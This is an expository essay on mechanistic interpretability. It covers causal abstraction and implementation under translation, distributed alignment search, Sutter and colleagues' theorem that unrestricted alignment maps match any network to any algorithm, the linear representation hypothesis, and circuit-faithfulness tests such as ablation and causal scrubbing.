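Setting variables has two properties that some collections of interventionals lack. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and if we set the same variable twice, only the second setting counts. Setting digits has both properties, but flipping a yes-or-no variable lacks the second, because flipping again undoes the first flip. A collection with both properties is called an intervention algebra, and the operations that correspond to setting translated variables always form one.

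Geiger, Harding and Icard combine translation with constructive abstraction to define implementation:

L implements H if H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L) for some translation τ in C.

In abstraction under translation, we first redescribe the network in new variables and then group those variables to get the algorithm. We allow only translations from a class C, such as rotations, all linear functions or all invertible functions, and the choice of C can determine whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed that with no restriction on C, nearly every network implements every algorithm.

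### A circuit with an idle part

A second example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how much a translation can do. It is a small logic circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1. It has two variables between the inputs and the output:

- D₁ is 1 if the left pair matches.
- D₂ is 1 if the answer to the whole puzzle is True. A single rule computes it directly from all four inputs.

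The output is a copy of D₂, and D₁ has no effect on anything.

The pair-comparison algorithm has different variables, B₁ for "the left pair matches" and B₂ for "the right pair matches", but we can work out both from D₁ and D₂. B₁ is the same as D₁. The answer to the puzzle is True exactly when the pairs both match or both differ, so we can infer B₂ from the answer and B₁.

| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
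| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has a different combination of B₁ and B₂, so the translation is invertible. The translated circuit is exactly the pair-comparison algorithm.

In the earlier input (0, 1, 1, 1), the left pair differs and the answer is False, so D₁ and D₂ are both 0. Setting B₁ to 1 in the algorithm changes the answer to True, because both pairs now count as matching. Setting D₁ to 1 in the circuit changes nothing, since D₁ is idle. To reproduce the algorithm's answer, a researcher has to rewrite the rules for both D₁ and D₂. D₁ becomes a constant 1, and D₂ becomes 1 when A₃ and A₄ are equal. They are equal here, so the circuit outputs True. To set B₁ to 0 instead, the researcher makes D₁ a constant 0 and makes D₂ equal to 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ.

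If C includes this translation, the circuit implements the pair-comparison algorithm. That verdict has some merit, because every change to a variable's value in the algorithm has a matching operation on the circuit that always gives the right result, and these operations combine correctly. They are enough for someone who only wants to control this circuit on its sixteen inputs.

But the circuit never combines a result about the left pair with a result about the right pair. B₁ affects the algorithm's answer, whereas D₁ affects nothing in the circuit, and the circuit's answer changes only because the researcher also changes D₂. Only the mapping compares the two results. Swapping one of the rotated network's inputs likewise requires changing two neurons at once, but that network's output depends on both of them.

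Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that many people will deny that this circuit runs the algorithm. If a child solved the puzzle this way, they write, we might not want to say that the child had found the pair-comparison method. They keep the permissive definition anyway and attribute the reluctance to our ideas about good explanation, which they treat as a separate matter. Others may prefer to make the definition stricter by making C smaller. Allowing only linear translations would exclude this mapping, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ gives B₂.

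Allowing only linear translations could exclude too much, though. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol's position in the order of magnitude of an activation pattern, not in its direction. For this reason, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues don't want a general theory to assume that linear translations are enough.

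### Distributed alignment search

Even if we allow only rotations, somebody has to find the right one. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds it by training. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated axes to assign to each high-level variable.
2. Start with a random rotation R of the layer's activations.
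3. Pick a base input and a source input. In the algorithm, give one variable the value it has on the source, and record the answer.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two sets of activations. Replace the base's coordinates on the assigned axes with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's. Adjust R slightly so that the algorithm's answer becomes more likely, and leave the network's own weights as they are.
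6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, and then measure interchange intervention accuracy.

If P is the operation that keeps the assigned coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activations in step 4 are

h_new = R⁻¹(P R h_source + (1 − P) R h_base).

The researcher can also swap several variables at once, with a different source for each. Changing the coordinate on one rotated axis doesn't change the others, because the axes are at right angles.

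R can be trained because a small change in R makes a small change in the result, so the method can improve R step by step, as in ordinary network training. Groups of neurons can't be chosen this way directly, because a neuron is either in a group or not.

In the trained hierarchical equality network described earlier, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a rotation that gave perfect agreement with the pair-comparison algorithm, but they found no grouping of neurons that did. Their tests therefore supported an abstraction under translation with C limited to rotations, but could not show that the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard see this as confirming a lesson from 1980s neural network research, that training tends to spread information over overlapping patterns of neurons.

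This result is more convincing than the match with the idle circuit, because a rotation can compute much less. It only forms weighted sums of activations, whereas the circuit's translation had to test D₁ and D₂ for equality. But a rotation still has many adjustable angles in a large layer, with 120 for 16 neurons and more than eight million for 4,096. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that more powerful searches are also more likely to overfit, by finding a variable that is present only on the inputs used for the search.

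### Approximate matches

Most trained networks match a simple algorithm only approximately, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also define degrees of agreement. A researcher has to choose how to score the similarity of two outcomes, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to summarise the scores. Interchange intervention accuracy averages over swaps and compares only outputs, so it is less demanding than exact transformation, which also requires the intermediate variables to agree. Beckers and colleagues proposed using the largest disagreement instead of an average. A network with 99% interchange intervention accuracy could still score very badly on that measure if it failed seriously on a single intervention.

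Approximation also affects whether we can say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network treats two particular items as the same when they are different, and so gets some answers wrong. Strictly speaking, it implements a variant of pair-comparison with that exception written into the equality test. But if the variant is the right description, the network has followed its algorithm perfectly and has not mistaken one item for the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we can speak of a mistake inside the network only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one.

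### What makes a good variable

All these definitions test variables that somebody has already proposed. Research on causal models outside AI offers some guidance on which ones to propose.

Total cholesterol is an example of a bad variable. Researchers once thought it caused heart disease and tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to total cholesterol being the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, and a model with total cholesterol as its only cause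 cannot be an exact transformation of the model with both types.

The sum h₁ + h₂ in the hand-built network is also a total, but it does not have this problem, because the later layers respond in the same way whichever neuron a researcher uses to raise it. A general test for a high-level variable is whether different ways of setting it to the same value have the same effects.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, use this test to construct variables from data. They put two detailed states in the same class if and only if both give every outcome the same probability. These classes form the coarsest description that keeps all the information about causes. They tested the method on a simulation in which 100 neurons responded to 10,000 images. Half of the neurons reacted to horizontal and vertical bars, while the other half sometimes fired in a rhythm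 unrelated to the images. The method recovered the four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both and neither) and ignored the rhythm.

The same criterion, applied to h₁ and h₂ in the hand-built network, would give us the variable "the left pair matches" without anyone having to propose it. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect whatever the other two neurons do, and (0, 0) has a different effect. But if we apply the criterion to all four neurons together, it merges "both pairs match" with "neither pair matches", because both lead to True, so we keep only the final answer and lose the algorithm's two variables. The criterion can determine which values of a given part to group together, but we still have to choose which part of the network to apply it to.

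The philosopher James Woodward has also proposed criteria for choosing variables. One is proportionality, which means that a cause should be only as specific as its effect requires. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate it with Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to give crimson as the cause, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Another criterion is stability, which means that the relation between cause and effect should continue to hold when background conditions change. Weichwald and Peters (2020) make a similar point about models of the brain in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*. If a model fails in new subjects or conditions that should not affect the mechanism, it may include variables that are not causes, or its variables may have the wrong level of detail.

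Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give advice on three aspects of the choice:

- **Number of variables.** Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot show that Suzy broke it. It also needs variables for whose rock hit the bottle.
- **Range of values.** To explain why a stuck door opened, it may be enough to record whether somebody gave it a solid push. If a light push would also have set off an alarm, the variable needs a third value.
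- **Logical independence.** "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" should not both be variables, because nobody can make the second true and the first false.

The last of these would rule out an algorithm for hierarchical equality that has "the left pair matches" and "both pairs match" as separate variables, because setting the first to False and the second to True would be a contradiction.

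Halpern and Hitchcock do not think such advice will usually single out one set of variables, and they regard the choice as partly subjective. Once someone has chosen the variables, however, the world determines which equations are correct. Similarly, a researcher chooses which axes to swap along in a network, but not what the network outputs after the swap.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, argue that for some variables even the direction of causation depends on which changes an experimenter can make, as well as on the system itself. For example, a system might have four quantities, where Y₁ always copies X₁ and X₂ always copies Y₂. Let X be the average of X₁ and X₂, and let Y be the average of Y₁ and Y₂. One experimenter can change only X₁ and Y₁. Adding 2 to X₁ also adds 2 to Y₁, so both averages rise by 1, while adding 2 to Y₁ raises only Y. This experimenter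 will conclude that X causes Y. Another experimenter, who can change only X₂ and Y₂, will conclude that Y causes X, even though neither is wrong about the four quantities.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia define causal direction in terms of a set of elementary actions. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes the relation. In their example, a player with an urn of red and blue balls can exchange a ball of one color for a ball of the other, or add or remove a red ball. An exchange changes the number of blue balls but preserves the relation between the two numbers, because the total stays fixed. Adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. Under the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead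 of red ones, the direction would be reversed.

Similarly, the idle circuit contains the variable "the right pair matches" if rewriting the rules for D₁ and D₂ together counts as one elementary action, but not if each rule has to be changed separately. In the examples with averages and the urn, the limits on what an experimenter or player can do determine which actions are elementary. A researcher can change any activation or rule in an artificial network, so counting a swap along a rotated axis as a single action needs some other justification.

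## A theorem and its experiments: any network can be mapped to any algorithm

If implementation depends on translating a network into new variables, researchers have to decide which translations to allow. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, if every invertible translation is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it. Putnam could argue that a rock runs a program because his definition ignored what would have happened in other conditions. Sutter and colleagues' result holds even though their definition also requires the network to respond correctly to interventions.

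### The theorem and its assumptions

Take any network and any algorithm that compute the same function. According to the theorem, some alignment map gives the network's activations new coordinates in which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The map may redescribe each hidden layer differently, but it has to leave the inputs and the final answers alone. The match covers every intervention that uses values the network reaches on some input, or reaches after other interventions of this kind. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

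1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images are both countable.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, ten times over, and never found two with the same activations.
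3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it, with no tie. This can fail in theory for language models with very large vocabularies, but in practice all words seem to remain reachable.
4. The network is large enough. It must have a separate neuron for each high-level variable, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
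5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The last assumption is necessary because an alignment map cannot correct a network's wrong answers when there is no intervention. In that case, the researcher translates the activations into new coordinates and back, which leaves the output unchanged.

### A map that contains the answers

A very small network can show how the proof works. Suppose each input to hierarchical equality is four digits, each 0 or 1, and the 16 possible inputs are numbered in order, from 1 for (0, 0, 0, 0) to 16 for (1, 1, 1, 1). The network's last hidden layer has two neurons, u and v. The value of u is 1 if the correct answer is True and −1 if it is False, and the value of v is the input's number. The network ignores v and outputs True when u is positive.

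Nothing this layer does resembles the first-item algorithm, but a researcher can still make the two match. The alignment map gives each of the 16 ordinary states two new coordinates, p and q, and sets both to the input's number. The researcher assigns p to the variable "the first item". The assignment is legitimate because p determines the first item, which is 0 for inputs 1 to 8 and 1 for inputs 9 to 16.

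Now suppose the base is (0, 1, 1, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). These are inputs 8 and 9, and the answer to both is False. Swapping in the source's p gives the coordinates (9, 8), which no input produces. The first-item algorithm would combine the source's first item with the base's other three, giving (1, 1, 1, 1), and return True. So the researcher defines the map so that (9, 8) translates back into u = 1 and v = 908. No input produces that state either, so the map is free to use it, and the network outputs True because u is positive.

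The researcher can also match the same network to the algorithm whose only variable is "the left pair matches" by changing just the sign of u. That algorithm would take a mismatch on the left from the source and a match on the right from the base, so it would answer False.

| State | p, q | u, v under the first-item map | u, v under the left-pair map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1, 1, 1) | 8, 8 | −1, 8 | −1, 8 |
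| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 9, 9 | −1, 9 | −1, 9 |
| Base, with p from the source | 9, 8 | 1, 908 | −1, 908 |
| Network's answer after the swap | | True | False |

Swaps between different inputs can produce 240 mixed states. For each one, the researcher sets u according to the algorithm's answer and v to 100p + q, which is different for every state. No permitted swap reaches the remaining points of the plane, so the map can pair them up in any one-to-one way.

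The map is therefore a lookup table containing 240 of the algorithm's answers. The network supplies a record of which input it received and a way to produce either answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the detailed model represents each variable. In this example, p and q each identify the whole input, and p is connected to the first item only by the researcher's label.

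The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. The map gives every state that occurs a set of coordinates, each of which identifies the state by itself. A swap then mixes coordinates from two states, and the map sends the mixture to an unused state from which the rest of the network produces the required answer. The spare neuron carries the values of earlier variables forward. There are always enough unused states, even with infinitely many inputs. The inputs are countable, so the mixtures are too. But any state that yields an answer without a tie is surrounded by a small region that yields the same answer, and that region contains uncountably many states.

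Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples could find it. They ran experiments to see how close training would come to finding one.

### Three algorithms on the equality task

Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search on hierarchical equality, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was more than 99% accurate. They compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the method searches for groups of neurons. The orthogonal map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network (a RevNet), so its inputs can be recovered from its outputs. For each algorithm, they used 1.28 million swaps for training and tested the result on 10,000 new ones.

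The identity map generally did worst. With orthogonal maps, the scores for the pair-comparison and left-pair algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, as they had in the original experiments by Geiger, Wu and colleagues. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer. A researcher who used only orthogonal maps would conclude that the network computes the two facts about pairs early on and no longer holds them in a usable form by the third layer, but that conclusion depends on the choice of map.

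Sutter and colleagues then tested an untrained network with random weights. With the most complex maps, it scored over 80% for the pair-comparison algorithm. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually during training.

The exception was the first-item algorithm, which stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, under all three kinds of map, although the theorem guarantees a perfect match. The non-linear map did not exceed 55% even on the swaps it was trained on. But when Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, the map scored over 99% on them. They think the RevNet was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

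Their measurements suggest why the first-item algorithm needs a more complicated map than the others. In the third layer, the closest two inputs that agreed on both facts about pairs were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that disagreed on either fact were about 0.015 apart. Between the raw inputs, these distances were 0.085 and 0.16. So the network had moved inputs that agree on both facts close together without quite merging them, and a map that recovers the first item has to separate them again. Geiger and colleagues' remark that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required interventions applies to the first-item algorithm and not to the other two. In effect, the size of the RevNet limited which maps were available, although nobody had chosen that size for this purpose.

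These networks had learned their own solutions, so nobody could be sure which algorithms they implemented. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to run a particular algorithm. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair also matches. An "expanded" algorithm checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then answers True if either check succeeds. A "factored" algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers True if both checks succeed. The table gives the approximate scores in the second layer, where the training had placed the variables.

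| Network trained to run | Algorithm tested | Identity and orthogonal maps | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded | Expanded | 100% | Almost no difference between the two |
| Expanded | Factored | 75% | Almost no difference between the two |
| Factored | Factored | 100% | 100% |
| Factored | Expanded | 65% | 100% |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm both times, and the non-linear maps could not. This is good evidence against unrestricted maps but weaker evidence for linear ones, because the training had put each variable into its own group of neurons, where a simple map can most easily recover it.

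### Language models that cannot do the task

Indirect object identification is a more realistic task, in which a language model must complete a sentence with a name. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the right continuation is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. They looked for this algorithm in the Pythia models, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training.

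Of the four model sizes tested (31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, untrained models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly. The two smaller models could also be matched after training, though less accurately than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information it needs.

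The researchers tracked the largest model's scores during training. The model began to get the task right at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect score at every stage, including before training began. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability. This pattern did not hold in every training run. Of five further runs of the same model, one never learned the task, and in another the researchers found no match even with complex maps, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

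Models that fail at the task can still score high, even though the theorem does not cover them, because interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap. Suppose we reverse the sign of u for all 16 ordinary inputs in the toy network. Every ordinary answer is now wrong, but the map still sends the 240 mixed states to the same places as before, so every swap between different inputs still comes out right. Similarly, an untrained language model can produce the wrong name without a swap and the right one after a swap, because the map has learned where to send the mixed states. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside its score would reveal these cases, but it would not help with a network that performs the task well and matches several algorithms.

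For the untrained model, the map seems to have learned something specific to the names in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on new names, they could no longer find a match, whereas the fully trained model still matched perfectly. This suggests that requiring the map to generalise could be a remedy.

### A dilemma, and an older dispute about probes

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses but stores in some other form, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. For example, a near-perfect score in the third layer of the equality network could mean that the network stores the facts about pairs there in a non-linear code, or that the RevNet computed them from traces of the input.

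A compromise would be to allow maps of moderate complexity, but researchers would then have to decide how much complexity is moderate. They had already argued about this for probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A simple probe may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way, while a powerful one may memorise the property instead of finding it in the network.

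Researchers proposed several ways to account for a probe's complexity. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels, which it can only memorise. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported accuracy and complexity side by side, without choosing a single best balance. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) measured how briefly the labels can be described using the activations, which penalises complicated probes. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the dispute.

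A probe can detect information that the network never uses. Interventions were meant to avoid this problem by changing the activations and observing the output, which tests whether the network uses the information. This works when the map is simple. But with a powerful enough map, the intervention can itself connect the information to the output, as in the toy network, where v had no influence on the answer until the map gave it some.

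### Do networks store information linearly?

The dilemma would be much less serious if networks stored everything linearly, since linear maps would then miss nothing. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activation space, such as lines and planes. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

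The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The weak form holds only that some of them are, which is easy to support but doesn't predict whether the next feature, or the features of the next model, will be linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them out linearly. A network can do both for a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so having fewer neurons than features is no reason to reject the hypothesis.

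There is plenty of evidence for linear codes. The survey lists many linearly coded features in several language models, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model wrote about the bridge when they increased the activity along it. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), there is reason to expect such codes because so much of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, which make features along linear directions easy to manipulate. Mathematical results also support linear codes, but Lee and colleagues point out that the main ones apply only to a model's final layer.

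Other features do not fit a single direction. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some represent numbers along a spiral when they add. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which refusal and truthfulness span several dimensions. Linearity can also depend on the training data. In two models, researchers found linear representations of relations that come up often in text, such as that between a country and its capital, but not of rarer ones, such as that between a company and its chief executive.

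How much these cases matter depends on the version of the hypothesis. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane as easily as a line, so a researcher can assign two rotated axes to "day of the week" and swap both. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn treat linearity as a matter of how features add and scale, and allow a feature to have several dimensions. The sequence-repeating networks of Csordás and colleagues are a harder case, because no rotation can separate a pattern's size, which encodes position, from its direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ over which representations count as the same, and the disagreement about circles seems to be over the same question.

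A failed linear search can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable. One team trained a language model on move sequences from the board game Othello and concluded that it represented the board non-linearly, because linear probes could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the model linearly represented a variable nobody had tried, which was whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for this variable were right 99% of the time in a middle layer.

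Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large pretrained language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, think the evidence for non-linear codes is growing. They discuss Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers correctly over 99% of the time, although rotations fail to locate a variable for carrying the one. The model may store the carry non-linearly, or it may add without carrying. A slightly more flexible linear map produces a spurious match, so restricting maps to linear ones does not entirely prevent false matches.

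*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* concludes that the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformer language models and that linear methods are still worth using alongside others. That seems right, and it makes linear maps a sensible place to start, but a failed linear search is not good evidence that a variable is absent. Researchers also can't easily use alignment maps to test the hypothesis, because choosing a map requires an assumption about how the network encodes variables. Sutter and colleagues noticed that linear maps tracked the language model's ability better than non-linear maps did. They were inclined to count this as evidence for linear encoding, but admit that they could not justify doing so formally.

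### Implementation as control

Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem's conclusion. They regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the ones philosophers had discussed before, but they keep their definition and do not insist on any particular limit on translations.

Geiger and colleagues start from a view of causal explanation associated with Woodward, on which we look for causes to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and to be able to change the result. The kind of map in the proof lets a researcher do both. In the toy network, a researcher can set "the first item" to either value and get exactly the answer that the first-item algorithm predicts. In networks with several variables, the researcher can set one and leave the others unchanged. Geiger and colleagues read the proof as a method for building such controls. They argue that anyone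 who wants to exclude these mappings has to appeal to something besides control, such as the naturalness of the groupings or an independent theory of what the network represents.

They compare the theorem with results about "internal models", such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome those results because they let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from its success at a task. Like the theorem, those results put no limit on the mapping between the agent and the structure.

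The researcher does gain control over the toy network, but does so by working out the algorithm's 240 answers beforehand and writing them into the map. Setting u directly would control the output just as well, without any mention of a first item. The reply also implies that a competent network implements both pair-comparison and first-item, so the original question of which one it implements has no useful answer. However, the reply does not commit Geiger and colleagues to saying that an untrained Pythia model implements the algorithm for indirect objects. Without interventions, such a model's outputs don't match the algorithm's, so it fails even the minimal definition.

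As with the idle circuit, Geiger and colleagues hold that a claim of implementation can be true and still explain very little. For a single network whose behaviour is fixed and fully specified, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand than this kind of control. But researchers are almost never in that position. They usually want to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, and Geiger and colleagues agree that not every mapping is suitable for that.

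## Tests of faithfulness and a count of the explanations that pass them

Researchers who use an alignment map start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Many researchers instead start by finding a circuit that seems responsible for some behaviour, and then work out what each part does. The parts are usually whole neurons or attention heads, so there is no flexible map that could contain a lookup table. But researchers still have to show that they chose the right parts. Their usual evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and observing what happens to the output.

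### Three tests for a circuit

The best-known example is a circuit for indirect object identification (completing "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann"). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The circuit has 26 heads, including three main groups. One group detects that a name has occurred before, another steers attention away from the repeated name, and a third, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

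A language model gives every possible next word a score. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the right name's score minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. To run the circuit alone, they set every head outside the circuit to its average value on similar sentences with three unrelated names. They then proposed three criteria, in which F is the average performance, M the full model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without the parts in K.

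- Faithfulness: the circuit reproduces the behaviour, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: nothing outside the circuit matters. For every set K of the circuit's parts, removing K from both the circuit and the model leaves them performing about equally well, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- Minimality: nothing inside the circuit is idle. For every part v there is some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference to performance.

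"Faithfulness" is too strong a name for the first criterion, because a circuit can match a model's outputs without including everything the model uses. For example, if a network has two identical paths, P and Q, and gives the right answer when either works, a circuit containing only P can match the network's outputs even though it omits Q.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
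| P alone | Yes | No, because the network still works without P | Yes |
| P and Q | Yes | Yes | Yes, because P matters once Q is gone |
| P, Q and an idle head | Yes | Yes | No |

GPT-2 has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The resulting circuit reached 87% of the model's performance, and every head in it made a difference of at least 1%. It also seemed complete when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, almost as large as the model's entire performance. On the faithfulness test, a simpler circuit without the backup heads differed from the model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit,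 so a researcher using that test alone would have chosen the circuit that leaves more out.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) later examined six circuits from the literature and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

Researchers also disagree about what "minimal" means. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines several grades of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part makes it fail, and cardinally minimal if no smaller circuit passes. P and Q together are not even locally minimal, since the circuit still passes when either path loses a part. P alone and Q alone can both be cardinally minimal if they are equally small. Looking for the smallest circuit would then give two answers, each omitting half of what the network does.

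### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduces a method that tests both which parts belong to a circuit and whether researchers have correctly described what those parts compute. Ablating everything outside the circuit does not test the description. A hypothesis about what each part computes implies that many activations are interchangeable, so the method swaps them and checks whether performance stays the same.

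Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer True if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing relevant. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's activations should be interchangeable, because both first numbers are above 3. D's should be too, because the answer is True for both inputs. But B's activations are not interchangeable, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

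The full procedure works backwards from the output. For each part that matters, it picks a random input on which the hypothesis gives that part the same value, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. It makes all the replacements in a single run, which in one experiment combined activations from up to 51 inputs. Ordinary interchange interventions, by contrast, usually test for a predicted change in the output.

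Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A score of 100% means that the replacements did no harm, and 0% means that the network did as badly as if someone had shuffled the correct answers. Two versions of a hypothesis about how the network checks the brackets scored 88% and 84%, and a more detailed version that combined them scored 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, so the test is harder for them to pass. A simple account of induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, recovered only 35% of performance, but recovered 86% after several amendments.

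A wrong hypothesis can still score high. If two properties always occur together in the data, they permit the same replacements, so the method cannot show which one a part detects. A hypothesis can also score higher if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret, and one of the method's authors later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". A score of 72% shows that something is wrong or missing, but not whether it is a detail or the main mechanism. According to a comment in the same discussion, such results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research.

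### How the score changes with the ablation

The 87% for the GPT-2 circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit with different procedures.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
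|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Insert values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the positions in the text that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
| Take a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

A score above 100% means that the circuit's margin in favor of the right name is larger than the full model's. The last row reflects only a change in how the score is averaged. Suppose the model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both total 5, so the circuit scores 100%. But the separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on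 many individual sentences.

A claim about which algorithm a model runs shouldn't depend on the order in which a researcher takes averages. Some of the other choices in a faithfulness test are less arbitrary, because they change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program instead of trained. The program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the transformer carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. If a researcher ablates the connection by setting it to zero, the program loses that information and fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit. It doesn't belong if the researcher instead inserts its value from another text, because nothing changes.

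Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on this transformer, and none had fully recovered the "true" circuit. Miller and colleagues found that the "true" circuit was based on ablation to zero, while the methods used values from other inputs. When they used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The correct circuit therefore depends on the ablation, even when researchers know the full program. For the GPT-2 circuit, similarly, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while averages suit one who wants to know only how the model chooses between names.

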